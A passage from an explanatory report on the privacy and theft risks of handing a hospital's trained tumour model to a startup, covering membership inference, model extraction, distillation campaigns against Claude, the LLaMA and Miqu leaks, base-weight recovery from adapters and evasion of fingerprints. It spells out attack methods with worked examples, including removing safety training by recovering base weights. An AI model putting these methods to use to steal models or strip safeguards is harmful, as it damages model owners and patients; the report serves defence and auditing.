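| Nothing | 60,000 | 15,000 |
| The output is a model file | 17,060 | 1,853 |
| The model is also accurate | 2,470 | 53 |
| The code also does not memorise records on purpose | about 3 | 1 |
| The code follows DLBox's rules | 0 | 0 |

The figures for accurate models are probably too low. They are based on the assumption that writing data directly into a model ruins its accuracy, but Song's team overwrote more than half of each weight without ruining accuracy. At that rate, an accurate model could carry about 1,000 chest X-rays instead of 53.

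The zeros in the last row are also weaker evidence than they appear. Hur and colleagues entered zero for the attacks that the rules are meant to block, without running them. The attack they did run against DLBox, the 2015 model inversion method, failed in all 100 attempts, but that method seldom recovers real records anyway.

DLBox does not prevent the memorisation that happens in honest training, so the startup can still try the attacks from the earlier sections. Differential privacy would limit this memorisation if the hospital controls the code that applies it. Treating all records equally may also be too weak a standard, since a loss function could in principle push the model to memorise every record equally.

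Hur and colleagues point out another gap. If the startup knows a patient's age and rare diagnosis, it could write a preparation step that blanks every record without those details. All the records go through the same step, so the code passes, but the model then learns from that patient alone. Hur and colleagues consider the danger limited because the startup has to know something about the patient already, though an insurer or employer often would.

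Some legitimate training methods break the rules. Developers often repeat examples from rare classes so that the model learns to recognise them, and a hospital with few images of an unusual tumour might need this. Hur and colleagues suggest relaxing the rule to allow repetition if every example in a class is repeated equally often. Developers also want to look at some of the data while they fix errors, so DLBox lets the hospital release a limited number of results that break the rules. The suggested limit is between a few tens and a hundred records, and the hospital should treat them all as leaked.

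None of the three rules covers the weights that training starts from. Feng and Tramèr's traps work through ordinary gradients under equal treatment, so a tampered base model would probably pass. A trap responds to a single patient, and the others add nothing to its gradient, so combining the gradients of many patients would not hide that patient, contrary to what Hur and colleagues expect. A hospital that uses DLBox would still have to choose the base model itself or train from random weights that its own software generates.

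## Is query access safer than handing over the weights?

The hospital could keep the model on its own servers and only answer queries. The startup couldn't then read records hidden in the digits of the weights, and the hospital could see the startup's queries. But query access does much less to prevent membership inference, and it gives the startup and its competitors a way to copy the model.

### Telling whose records were used

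LiRA and RMIA need only the model's confidence in the correct answer, so a service that reports its confidence gives attackers what they need. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, give a theoretical reason why the weights might add nothing. They treat training as a random process that favours weights θ with a low total loss on the training records:

P(θ) ∝ exp(−total loss on the training records / *T*)

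Here *T* sets how random the process is. Adding a record to the training data adds its loss to the total and changes nothing else. The evidence that the hospital used the record therefore comes down to

score = (typical loss without the record − the model's loss on the record) / *T*

As in LiRA, the attacker can estimate the typical loss on the record from models trained without it. If the typical loss is 0.31, the hospital's model has a loss of 0.03, and *T* is 0.1, the score is (0.31 − 0.03)/0.1 = 2.8. That multiplies the odds that the record was in the training data by *e*^2.8, or about 16. The weights affect the score only through the loss, which an attacker can calculate from the model's answer.

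Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, object that ordinary training does not work like this. It takes steps that never shrink to zero, and where it ends up also depends on the slope and curvature of the loss. Their attack uses the weights to estimate how strongly the record would have pushed them, and whether that push lines up with the push from the other records. This table gives the share of training records that each attack found at a false positive rate of 0.1%:

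| Data | LiRA, queries only | Attack that uses the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 0.98% | 7.52% |
| Images of clothing | 0.63% | 0.89% |
| Handwritten digits, odd or even | 0.63% | 0.51% |

The new attack did much better on the shopping records, but it needs all the other training records and works far less well without them.

To test whether this extra knowledge explained the advantage, the researchers also gave it to a query-only attack, run on a smaller version of the shopping data. The attack with the weights scored a random training record above a random non-training record 79% of the time, compared with 74% for the query-only attack, so the weights themselves helped.

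Suri and colleagues recommend the method for audits, not as a practical attack. It needs all the other training records, which the startup doesn't have, but the hospital does and can use the method to check its own model. The tests used very small networks because the method works with a table of curvatures with a row and a column for every weight. For a tumour model with 20 million weights, the table would hold 400 trillion numbers, although approximations avoid storing them all.

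The weights also help an attacker who doesn't know how the hospital trained the model. *ImpMIA* starts from the equation that Haim's team used to recover training images, in which the weights are a sum of contributions from the training records. The attacker takes a pool of candidate records and works out how much each one contributes. Records with large contributions were probably in the training data.

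In a test on small photographs where the attacker knew the training settings, the source of the data and the share of members in the pool, LiRA found 7.6% of the members at a false positive rate of 0.01%, and *ImpMIA* found 3.7%. When the attacker knew none of this, LiRA found 2.3% and *ImpMIA* 5.3%. The pool has to include at least part of the training data, and a startup that specified the training would already know the settings, so the weights would probably add little to its membership inference. Jebreel and Sánchez also describe the gains from using the weights as marginal.

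### Returning only the label

The hospital could hide the confidence and return only "tumour" or "no tumour". Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, got around this by changing an image little by little until its label changed. Training images tend to need a larger change. In a logistic regression, the size of the change carries exactly the same information as the confidence *p*:

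distance to the boundary = |ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))| / length of the weight vector

On a CIFAR-100 model, this attack was right 88.0% of the time, compared with 88.1% for an attack that used the model's confidence scores. Calling every misclassified image a non-member was right 83.5% of the time. The attack took about 2,500 queries per image, which would have cost about 25 cents on a commercial service.

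A label-only attack also defeats protections that disguise the model's confidence, such as MemGuard, which alters the confidence scores but not the labels. On a dataset of Texas hospital stays, MemGuard cut the accuracy of a confidence-based attack from 84% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. An attack that added random noise to the records and checked the resulting labels was still 80% accurate.

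These models were heavily overfitted, and accuracy is a poor measure of whether an attacker can identify anyone with confidence. *Chameleon* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2023) found that existing label-only attacks were ineffective at low false positive rates. *OSLO* (2024) makes the same criticism and adds that these attacks typically need many queries. Chaudhari's team made the attacks stronger by adding records the attacker chose to the training data, which a startup could do if it contributed some of the scans. If the attacker can't add records, hiding the model's confidence scores makes it harder to identify a patient reliably.

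How the hospital trains the model also affects how much it leaks. Choquette-Choo's team found that when only a new last layer was trained on top of an existing model, all their attacks did no better than the simple rule about misclassified images. Training on shifted copies of each image raised one small model's accuracy on new images from 49.7% to 58.7%, but it also helped an attacker who queried the same shifted copies.

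### Recovering records without the weights

Reconstruction depends more on the form of release. Hintersdorf and Struppek (2023), in *Balancing Transparency and Risk*, argue that attacks on openly published models are also possible to some extent without the weights, but harder. For the attacks in the earlier sections, the difference ranges from none at all to complete protection:

| Attack | With the weights | With query access |
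|---|---|---|
| Reading records hidden in the digits of the weights | Possible | Not possible |
| Comparing the weights before and after fine-tuning | Possible | Not possible |
| Solving for a small network's training images | Possible | Requires a very accurate copy of the weights first |
| Giving a text model the start of a record | Possible, and the attacker can calculate the probability of each continuation | Possible, but may take thousands of attempts |
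| Building a picture of a typical member of a class | Possible | Possible, with thousands of queries |
| Reading a record from the labels of artificial images | Possible | Possible, with one query per image |

Query access protects a tumour classifier's training data better than a text model's, because a text model can write out a training record in an ordinary answer. It offers little protection against a malicious requester who wrote the training code and planned to collect the data through queries.

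### What the hospital can still change later

A hospital that runs a service can log every query. An attacker who uses the label-only method has to send thousands of slightly altered versions of one scan, which should stand out in the log. The hospital can also cap the number of queries, but Brännvall and colleagues warn that an attacker can get around it by opening many accounts. Extra accounts are less of a problem if the hospital serves one startup under contract than if anyone can sign up.

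Control matters most when something changes after the release. Suppose a patient withdraws consent and asks the hospital to delete their data. If the hospital runs the model as a service, it can train a new model without that patient's data and switch off the old one. If it has returned the weights, it can send the startup a new version but cannot ensure that every copy of the old one is deleted. A startup that kept both versions might compare them to learn about the patient whose data was removed.

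Removing a patient's record from a trained model is difficult even when the hospital controls the model. Retraining a large model takes a lot of computation. Methods that need less computation adjust the trained model to make it behave as if it had never seen the record, but the result must then be tested for any remaining influence. Brännvall and colleagues cite research showing that the usual tests overestimate the protection these methods provide.

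In one experiment, researchers removed the 10% of records most exposed to membership inference and trained new models from scratch on the rest. Some records that had been safe became exposed, possibly because they were now the most unusual ones left. The hospital therefore has to check a retrained model as carefully as the first one.

New attacks raise a similar problem. Before it returns the weights, the hospital can test the model against a stronger attacker than it expects, such as one who has all but one of the training records. This leaves a safety margin in case the startup later obtains more data, but it may not protect against a better method of attack. If the hospital provides only query access, it can still tighten its rules later, though an attacker can apply the new method to saved answers.

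A service has drawbacks for both sides. The hospital has to keep it running for as long as the startup sells its product, and the startup has to send its customers' scans to the hospital.

### Copying a simple model with three queries

The answers can also give away the model itself. Suppose the hospital offers a logistic regression that predicts a disease from two measurements, *x*₁ and *x*₂:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*))

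The attacker wants the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the constant *b*, known as the bias. Rearranging the formula turns each answer into a linear equation:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*

Three queries are enough:

| Query (*x*₁, *x*₂) | Answer *p* | ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), rounded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0 | *b* = 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.73 | 1 | *w*₁ = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.27 | −1 | *w*₂ = −1 |

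The attacker can now calculate the model's output for any patient without querying it. For (2, 1), the output is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that copying a model with *d* inputs takes *d* + 1 such queries. Copying their two-class regressions took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than 10 cents on Google's service at the time. The number of queries does not depend on the amount of training data, so a competitor can spend almost nothing to copy a model built on data that a hospital took years to collect. The team also copied models they had trained on Amazon's service, one of them with 650 queries in 70 seconds.

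The attack still worked when the models returned only labels, without confidence scores. It needed up to 100 times as many queries to build copies that agreed with the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs.

A copy can also make it easier to recover training data. The 2015 attack on a face recognition model needs about 20,600 queries to reconstruct one person's face, or roughly 800,000 for all 40 people in the model. Tramèr's team instead used 41,216 queries to copy the model and then ran the attack on the copy. The reconstructed faces looked the same as those from the original model. A cap of 100,000 queries would have prevented the direct attack on all 40 people but not the attack through the copy.

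Some models contain training records, so copying the model copies the records too. Tramèr's team showed this with a kernel logistic regression model that stored 20 images of handwritten digits. They recovered individual images by solving equations built from the model's answers to queries. When the model stored 1,257 images and the attacker looked for only ten, the results resembled averages of each digit. A hospital that offers query access to such a model therefore needs a strict limit on queries.

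### Exact copies of neural networks

Neural networks have many more parameters to recover. Tramèr's team copied one with 2,225 parameters almost perfectly, using 11,125 queries, or five per parameter. At that rate, copying a tumour model with 20 million parameters would mean querying it with 100 million scans.

A more precise method treats the network like a cipher whose key is the weights. It works on networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Suppose one unit computes max(0, 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ − 3), and the next layer multiplies the result by 5. While 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ is below 3, the unit is off and adds nothing to the output. While the unit is on, the output rises by 10 for each increase of 1 in *x*₁ and falls by 5 for each increase of 1 in *x*₂.

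An attacker who finds the point where the slope changes learns that the two weights are in the ratio 2 to −1, and the location of that point gives the constant. The attacker cannot tell whether the weights are 2 and −1 or 4 and −2, but the next layer can make up for the difference. By repeating this for every unit, layer by layer, the attacker gets a network that behaves the same way as the original.

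In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov copied a 100,000-parameter network in under an hour, using about three million queries. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most 0.00000003. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) extended the method to a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters. Its new techniques, which took 30 minutes on a 256-core computer, replaced a step whose running time grew exponentially with the number of units.

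Both attacks used the network's numerical output. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presents the first version that needs only labels and tests it on networks with up to 100,000 parameters. According to *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), that version takes exponential time and works only on some models. The 2025 paper also questions whether a later method, designed to be fast enough for larger networks, achieves this.

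The most recent results show that rebuilding a network is still hard. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild two CIFAR-10 networks. Their copies agreed with the originals on only 56% and 58% of images, even though the experiments also used gradients, internal values and some of the true weights, none of which a customer would have. On two very small networks, agreement was about 99% or higher, but they note that matching predictions do not show that the weights match.

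*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) lists the assumptions behind such attacks: the attacker knows the architecture and can submit any input, and the network uses only ReLU units and calculates with high precision. A hospital can undermine several of these assumptions by keeping the architecture secret, rejecting inputs that do not look like scans and running the model at lower precision. An attacker therefore seems unlikely, for now, to copy a full-size tumour model exactly through queries alone.

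### The last layer of a commercial language model

Large language models are even harder to copy exactly. They take words as input, so an attacker cannot change the input by tiny amounts, and they contain components that the ReLU methods cannot handle. But Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the final layer of some OpenAI models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024).

The final layer of a language model turns the model's internal state, a list of perhaps 2,000 numbers, into a score for each of tens of thousands of tokens. If the state had only two numbers, every answer would be a mixture of the same two lists of scores, so once an attacker had two independent answers, every later one would be a combination of them. With a state of 2,048 numbers, the attacker needs slightly more than 2,048 answers to see that new ones add nothing. The number of independent answers reveals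 the size of the state, and the answers together reveal the layer's weights, apart from an unknown mixing of its columns.

Commercial services did not show all the scores. OpenAI's service returned only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise the scores of tokens they chose. The attackers raised the scores of one set of tokens after another so that each set appeared among the most likely, then calculated the tokens' original scores from the probabilities returned.

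"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" recovered the entire final layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 in queries. For gpt-3.5-turbo, it found the size of the internal state for under $200 and estimated that recovering the entire final layer would cost under $2,000. The researchers told the affected companies, and OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. The final layer is a small part of such a model, and having it isn't enough to run the model.

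### Imitating a model through distillation

A competitor who only wants a model that gives similar answers may not need the weights. In distillation, the competitor trains a new model on the tumour service's answers instead of the labels that the hospital's radiologists spent years producing.

The startup is especially well placed to do this. It had no scans when it approached the hospital, but its customers' scans now pass through its product, and the model returns an answer for each one. Over time, the startup could build a labelled collection without sending any unusual queries.

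AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to its model Claude without permission. It says they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a regular customer could easily reach, so a per-account cap would have had to be very strict to stop them. The figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses.

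ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a news report, describes further accusations that Anthropic made in September against seven companies. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to a single campaign by Alibaba. Some of the companies had reportedly fed their own users' conversations into Claude, much as the startup could do with its customers' scans. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026), Anthropic also said that companies had passed customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as their own, exposing sensitive military and government data.

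The same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory about such campaigns. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and says they spread their requests over cloud providers, resellers and proxy services to avoid detection. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and say it saves them considerable time and money. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) cautions that the published figures do not measure how much the practice matters to China's AI industry as a whole.

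A distilled copy answers the kinds of questions its maker asked much as the original would, but it may do badly on others. A copy of the tumour model could miss a rare tumour that never appeared in the queries. The copy may also lack protections that the original had. Anthropic says that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using AI to develop biological weapons. The copy's owner can still run it without limits, and the hospital cannot switch it off.

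The copy has its own weights, so its owner can't use it to read data hidden in the original's weights or to compare those weights with the base model's. The copy probably also reveals less about individual patients, because it can learn only from the original's answers. This offers little protection if the original is a text model whose answers repeat parts of patients' letters, because the copy would then be trained directly on those passages.

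## Can a returned model be kept from being copied or passed on?

Once the startup has the weights, the hospital depends on the honesty and security of the startup and of every employee or contractor who can open the file.

### Models that leaked after delivery

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, four text models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, the company gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. In March someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Copies spread through BitTorrent, a system in which users' computers pass pieces of a file directly to each other, so taking down a single website would not remove them.

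The leaders of the US Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) wrote to Meta that the full model had appeared there within days of the announcement. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, what safeguards it had used to keep the model from spreading, and what it had since done to track the copies.

Meta could still act against websites. On 20 March Meta (2023) sent a copyright notice to the code-sharing site GitHub about a repository for downloading LLaMA, and GitHub applied it to that repository and its offshoots, 403 in all. The notice did not remove the copies people already had. Nellis, in *Meta to continue releasing AI tools despite leak claims*, reported that the company would keep giving its models to approved researchers.

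The next case is closer to the hospital's because the model went to a business customer. Around 28 January 2024, an anonymous user posted a 70-billion-parameter model called Miqu on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. VentureBeat reported that the head of the French company Mistral soon confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. Mistral had given the customer a watermarked, quantised copy, in which each weight is rounded to fewer digits.

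Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, suggested on the model's page that the poster "might consider attribution", but Mistral didn't demand that the site remove the model. Rounding had lost some of the model's detail, but users wrote in the page's discussion, Hugging Face's *Might consider attribution*, that people had already converted it back to a more precise format several times and could train it further.

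A 2026 case involved access to a model but not to its weights. Anthropic had restricted its model Claude Mythos to selected organisations. According to Fortune (2026), which cites Bloomberg, a few members of a private online chat gained access on the day of the announcement. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used leaked information about the company's past practice to guess where the model was located. A company can stop this kind of access by changing passwords and addresses, but those changes would not have helped Meta or Mistral.

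### Recovering the base model from several versions

A returned model can also reveal the base model it came from. Suppose the hospital licenses a general image model from a third company and trains three adapters for it, to find tumours in the brain, lungs and liver. It merges each adapter into a separate copy of the base model's weights and sends the startup the three finished models. The startup never receives the base model, but it may be able to calculate the base model's weights from these three.

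An adapter of rank 1 can make only a very simple correction to a layer's table of weights. In the simplest case, it changes a single row:

| Row | Brain model | Lung model | Liver model | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, 1 | 2, 5 | 2, 5 | 2, 5 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 4, 4 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| 3 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 | 0, 2 | 6, 0 |

With only the brain and lung models, the startup can see that rows 1 and 2 differ, but not which version of each is the original. With the liver model as well, it can identify the originals, because each row is now the same in two of the three models.

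Real adapters change every number in the table a little, so no rows match exactly. But each merged table still has the form

merged table = base table + low-rank correction

One merged table isn't enough to recover the base table, because any low-rank correction would fit. Further models help because they all share the same base table, so each adds only the unknowns in its own correction. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, each further model adds 16.8 million known numbers and, with a rank-16 correction, only about 131,000 unknowns.

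Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, solve for the base table by repeatedly refining a guess. Their first guess is the average of the merged tables. They subtract the guess from each merged table and estimate that model's correction by keeping only the strongest patterns in the difference, as many as the adapter's rank allows. They then subtract each estimated correction from its merged table and average the results to get a better guess.

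The attacker needs no training data and doesn't have to run the model. Each layer can be recovered separately, so many computers can share the work. A cluster of ordinary graphics cards can recover the base weights of Mistral-7B, a text model with seven billion parameters, in under five minutes. The attacker also doesn't need to know the adapters' ranks in advance. Horwitz and his co-authors estimated them from the differences between pairs of models and were right in all the hundreds of combinations they tried.

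This table shows how far a typical weight was from its original value, calculated from the squared errors they report:

| Model | Versions used | Error in a fine-tuned version | Error after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (ViT) | 5 | 5 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Image generator (Stable Diffusion) | 5 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mistral-7B, trained on example answers | 12 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
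| Mistral-7B, then trained on preferences | 8 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The Stable Diffusion adapters came from a public website where users share them, so the attack does not depend on adapters made for the experiment. The recovered generator produced almost the same pictures as the original.

The company that licensed the base model to the hospital would lose its technology this way. Patients could also be harmed, because the startup can subtract the recovered base weights from each tumour model and try the before-and-after comparisons that reveal what the fine-tuning data were like. For a text model, recovering the base weights also undoes any safety training that the adapters added.

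Horwitz and colleagues know of no defence against their attack, but it does not cover fine-tuning that changes every weight freely, which they expect to be the hardest case. The hospital could therefore fine-tune all the weights, or return only one merged model. Updates would need care, because each new version made from the same base with a new adapter gives the startup another table to work with. Several startups that each received one version could also pool them.

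### Keeping the base model away from the data holder or the customer

A fine-tuning service that only answers queries keeps its base model safe from this attack, but its customers have to upload their data. If the hospital won't send its scans to the base model's owner, and the owner won't send its weights to the hospital, they can use offsite-tuning. The owner keeps most of the base model and sends the hospital a few layers, usually the first and last, along with a compressed stand-in for the layers between them. The hospital uses its scans to train the layers it received, while the stand-in stays fixed. It then returns only the trained layers, and the owner puts them back into the full model.

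The stand-in has to be accurate enough for the trained layers to work in the full model. But if it is too accurate, the hospital has more or less received the base model. The trained layers can also leak patient data, as an adapter can, so the hospital has to check them before releasing them.

Offsite-tuning does not help a startup that wants to run the tumour finder on its own machines, because the finished model ends up with the owner of the base model. The startup has to query it through the owner or persuade the owner to hand it over.

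### Weights that run but are hard to copy

Some researchers have tried to build a model file that works normally but hides the original weights. TaylorMLP, a scheme from 2024, replaces the weights in some layers of a language model with other numbers that produce nearly the same output. The altered model can run up to eight times slower, so the owner can give it away and keep the fast original for paying customers. Its developers also claimed that nobody could fine-tune the altered version.

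The replacement numbers are the coefficients of a Taylor series, a standard way to approximate a curve near a chosen point. For a single weight *w*, they are

θ₁ = *w* × *f*′(*x*)  and  θ₂ = *w* × *f*″(*x*) / 2

and so on. Here *f* is the fixed curve that the network applies to its internal values, *f*′ is its slope and *f*″ is the rate at which the slope changes. The point *x* depends on another secret number in the model, so the recipient knows neither *w* nor *x*.

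Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, noticed that dividing one coefficient by another removes the weight:

θ₁ / (2 × θ₂) = *f*′(*x*) / *f*″(*x*)

Suppose *w* is 2 and *x* is 1. For SiLU, a common choice of *f*, the first derivative at 1 is 0.928 and the second is 0.302, so the file contains θ₁ = 1.86 and θ₂ = 0.302. The attacker divides θ₁ by 2θ₂ and gets about 3.07. Since *f* is public, the attacker can search for the point where the two derivatives have this ratio, using the other coefficients if more than one point fits. That point is *x* = 1, and dividing 1.86 by 0.928 gives the weight, 2.

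The attack recovered nearly all of the protected weights to within 1% of their true values:

| Model | Protected weights | Share recovered | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 28 million | 99.99% | 20 seconds | $0.01 |
| OPT-6.7B | 2.1 billion | 99.88% | 7 minutes | $0.17 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.4 billion | 100% | 5.3 minutes | $0.13 |
| Llama-2-13B | 2.8 billion | 100% | 9.5 minutes | $0.22 |

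All of this ran on one machine without a graphics processor. TaylorMLP's developers tested whether their scheme gave correct answers and how much it slowed the model down, but they did not define exactly what an attacker should be unable to do. Yang and colleagues want future schemes to come with such a definition, a proof, and serious attempts to break them. If an owner later discovers a flaw, they cannot switch the copies they have already released to a better scheme.

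Some cryptographic methods come with security proofs. The startup could run the model on encrypted weights, or two parties could compute the answer together without either seeing the whole model. Yang and colleagues write that these methods take orders of magnitude more time and computation than running the model normally, which for now rules them out for real-time use of large language models.

Special hardware is faster. The hospital could encrypt the model and release the key only to a sealed processor like the one DLBox uses. But here the processor would have to protect the weights on a machine that the startup may own. The startup could open the machine and attach equipment to the memory, with no time limit. Researchers have extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors this way, and an attacker with the right keys can fake the proof that the processor is sealed. The manufacturers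 generally don't promise protection against someone with physical access. Sealed hardware is therefore more useful in a data centre that the startup can't enter, although the hospital then has to trust whoever runs it.

Even a perfect lock would not stop the startup from distilling the model, and the hospital would not see the startup's queries. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a recipient with enough computing power can always distil a locked model into an unlocked one.

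### Proving that a model is a copy

If the hospital can't prevent copying, it may still want to prove that a competitor's tumour finder is a renamed copy of its own model. What it can prove depends on whether it can get the suspect model's weights or can only query the model.

Comparing two models' weights can give very strong evidence that one was copied from the other. Each layer of a network consists of many small units in an arbitrary order. If two people train networks from different random starting weights, unit 17 in one has no particular connection to unit 17 in the other. Fine-tuning changes the units but keeps their order.

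*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests whether one model descends from another by matching each unit in the first model to the most similar unit in the second, then checking whether the matched units are in the same order. With five units, unrelated models would line up perfectly by chance once in 120 times. With thousands of units per layer and dozens of layers, chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

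The team tested all 210 pairs among 21 models of the same design. The test detected all 69 related pairs, including one in which a model had trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of its parent's total. It also confirmed that Miqu descends from Meta's Llama 2, as Mensch had said. The probability of such a close match between unrelated models was too small for the computer to represent, even though the leak began with a quantised copy.

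A thief can defeat this version by shuffling the units, which does not affect the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues designed another test for layers in which each unit multiplies two values that come from separate sets of weights. Anyone who shuffles the units has to move both sets together, or the model stops working. The test matches the two models' units once by each value and checks whether the two matchings agree. It still recognised a descendant of Llama 2 after the researchers replaced any one of the model's 32 layers of this kind with a new one trained from scratch. The test has no exact error rate, but its results on 141 pairs of unrelated models were consistent with those expected from a test that has one.

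The test also counts two models as related if they were made separately from the same base. If the hospital started from a widely licensed image model, the competitor can say that it did the same, and the test would give the same result whether the competitor copied the hospital's model or made its own from that base. The test also does not detect imitation through distillation, because a distilled model starts from its own random weights.

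### Tracing a model through its answers

A competitor is more likely to offer a copied model as a service than to publish its weights. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) use only a suspect model's answers and the order of the owner's training data to test whether the suspect was derived from the owner's model. Models memorise more of the text from late in training, so the owner checks whether later texts are more predictable to the suspect model than earlier ones. If the owner shuffled the data before training, an unrelated model's predictions should not correlate with that order, so any clear correlation is evidence of copying.

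Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, an unrelated model would have had at most about a one in 100 million chance of showing so strong a correlation. They could also recognise a model from a few hundred tokens of its published text, but this required repeating the last part of the original model's training several times on reshuffled data and comparing the results.

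The owner needs only a record of the training order, which is easy to keep, and no hidden mark. But the hospital would have to send its training texts to the suspected service to see how predictable they are. If those texts are patients' letters, the test itself would disclose them. The experiments also used models trained on huge collections, so the method may not work as well for a model trained several times over on a hospital's few thousand letters.

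A simpler approach compares the suspect model's answers with those of the owner's model. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether the two agree more often than the owner's model agrees with a set of unrelated control models. This needs neither training data nor preparation. Kuditipudi and colleagues object that independently trained models can behave more alike than a model and its own descendant if they learned from similar data. Two good tumour-finding models should agree on most scans even if they are unrelated, so the hospital would have to choose its controls carefully.

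### Watermarks and fingerprints

The hospital could instead prepare a way to identify the model before releasing it. A watermark is a hidden signal in the model's weights or answers. A fingerprint is a secret question that only this model answers in a particular way. The owner can train the model to give that answer, or search for an odd question that already produces a distinctive one. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes TRAP, which finds a string of characters that makes the target model return a chosen answer while other models answer at random.

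Developers usually check that a fingerprint survives ordinary fine-tuning, but a thief who knows about fingerprints will do more than fine-tune the model. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tested ten schemes against someone who runs a stolen model as a service and tries to avoid detection. The thief knew how each scheme worked but not the secret questions, and the owner could only send queries.

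| Fingerprint schemes | Checks that failed to identify the model |
|---|---|
| Eight of the ten | 100% |
| EditMF | 94% |
| DSWatermark | 65% |

When Nasery and colleagues attacked ten fingerprinting schemes, the stolen models remained useful to their customers. Some of the schemes failed because they required an exact answer, which a thief can easily disrupt. *iSeal* (2025), a later scheme, accepts inexact matches. In its developers' experiments, it still worked when thieves altered the answers or trained the model to forget the fingerprint, while earlier schemes did much worse. However, Nasery and colleagues did not attack iSeal, and the ten schemes they did attack had also looked robust in their developers' own tests.

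Kuditipudi and colleagues cite research showing that fine-tuning often destroys a base model's watermark, so someone could remove the watermark without knowing it was there.

Fingerprints can still catch careless copying. Nasery and colleagues mention Llama3-V, a model published in 2024 without credit to the model it came from. Outsiders used queries to show the connection, and Llama3-V's developers withdrew it. But a dishonest owner can also look for questions on which somebody else's model happens to give the "right" answer, and then claim that model. The survey describes newer schemes that make such false claims harder by requiring the owner to aim for a specific signature.

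To find out who leaked a model, the hospital would need to put a different mark in each recipient's copy. Meta may have done this with LLaMA. Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker had left in a unique code meant for tracing leaks, but that Meta had taken no visible action several days later. Recipients who compare their copies may be able to find and remove the marks. If the hospital adds each mark with a separate low-rank adapter, these recipients will also have the several versions they need to recover the base model.

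### What a contract adds

LLaMA's licence did not prevent the leak, but it influenced people who wanted to stay within the law. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Stanford researchers built a model called Alpaca on LLaMA and withheld its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. The article predicts that conscientious researchers will follow the rules and bad actors will ignore them.

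A startup that sells medical software is more like the Stanford researchers than an anonymous user of 4chan. It has customers, investors and regulators, and the hospital knows who and where it is. A contract can limit who may open the file and on which machines, forbid the startup from passing the model on or training imitations from it, and require the startup to report a break-in. It can also set a penalty in advance, so the hospital doesn't have to prove what a leaked model was worth.

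None of these terms bind a stranger who downloads the file later. To stop a stranger, the hospital would need a right in the weights themselves, such as the copyright that Meta relied on. That claim is open to challenge. A GitHub post about Meta's notice suggested replying that nobody can hold copyright in a network trained on public data. The hospital's data are private, so its position may differ, but it would be unwise to depend on winning that argument.

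The contract can also make the technical tests more useful. If the hospital suspects that the startup has reused its model in another product, a right to inspect in the contract would let an independent expert compare the weights directly, without relying on fingerprints that the startup may have learned to suppress. The hospital should keep the exact file it sent, the starting weights and a record of the training order for the expert to use in the comparison.

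## What does differential privacy guarantee for a model that leaves?

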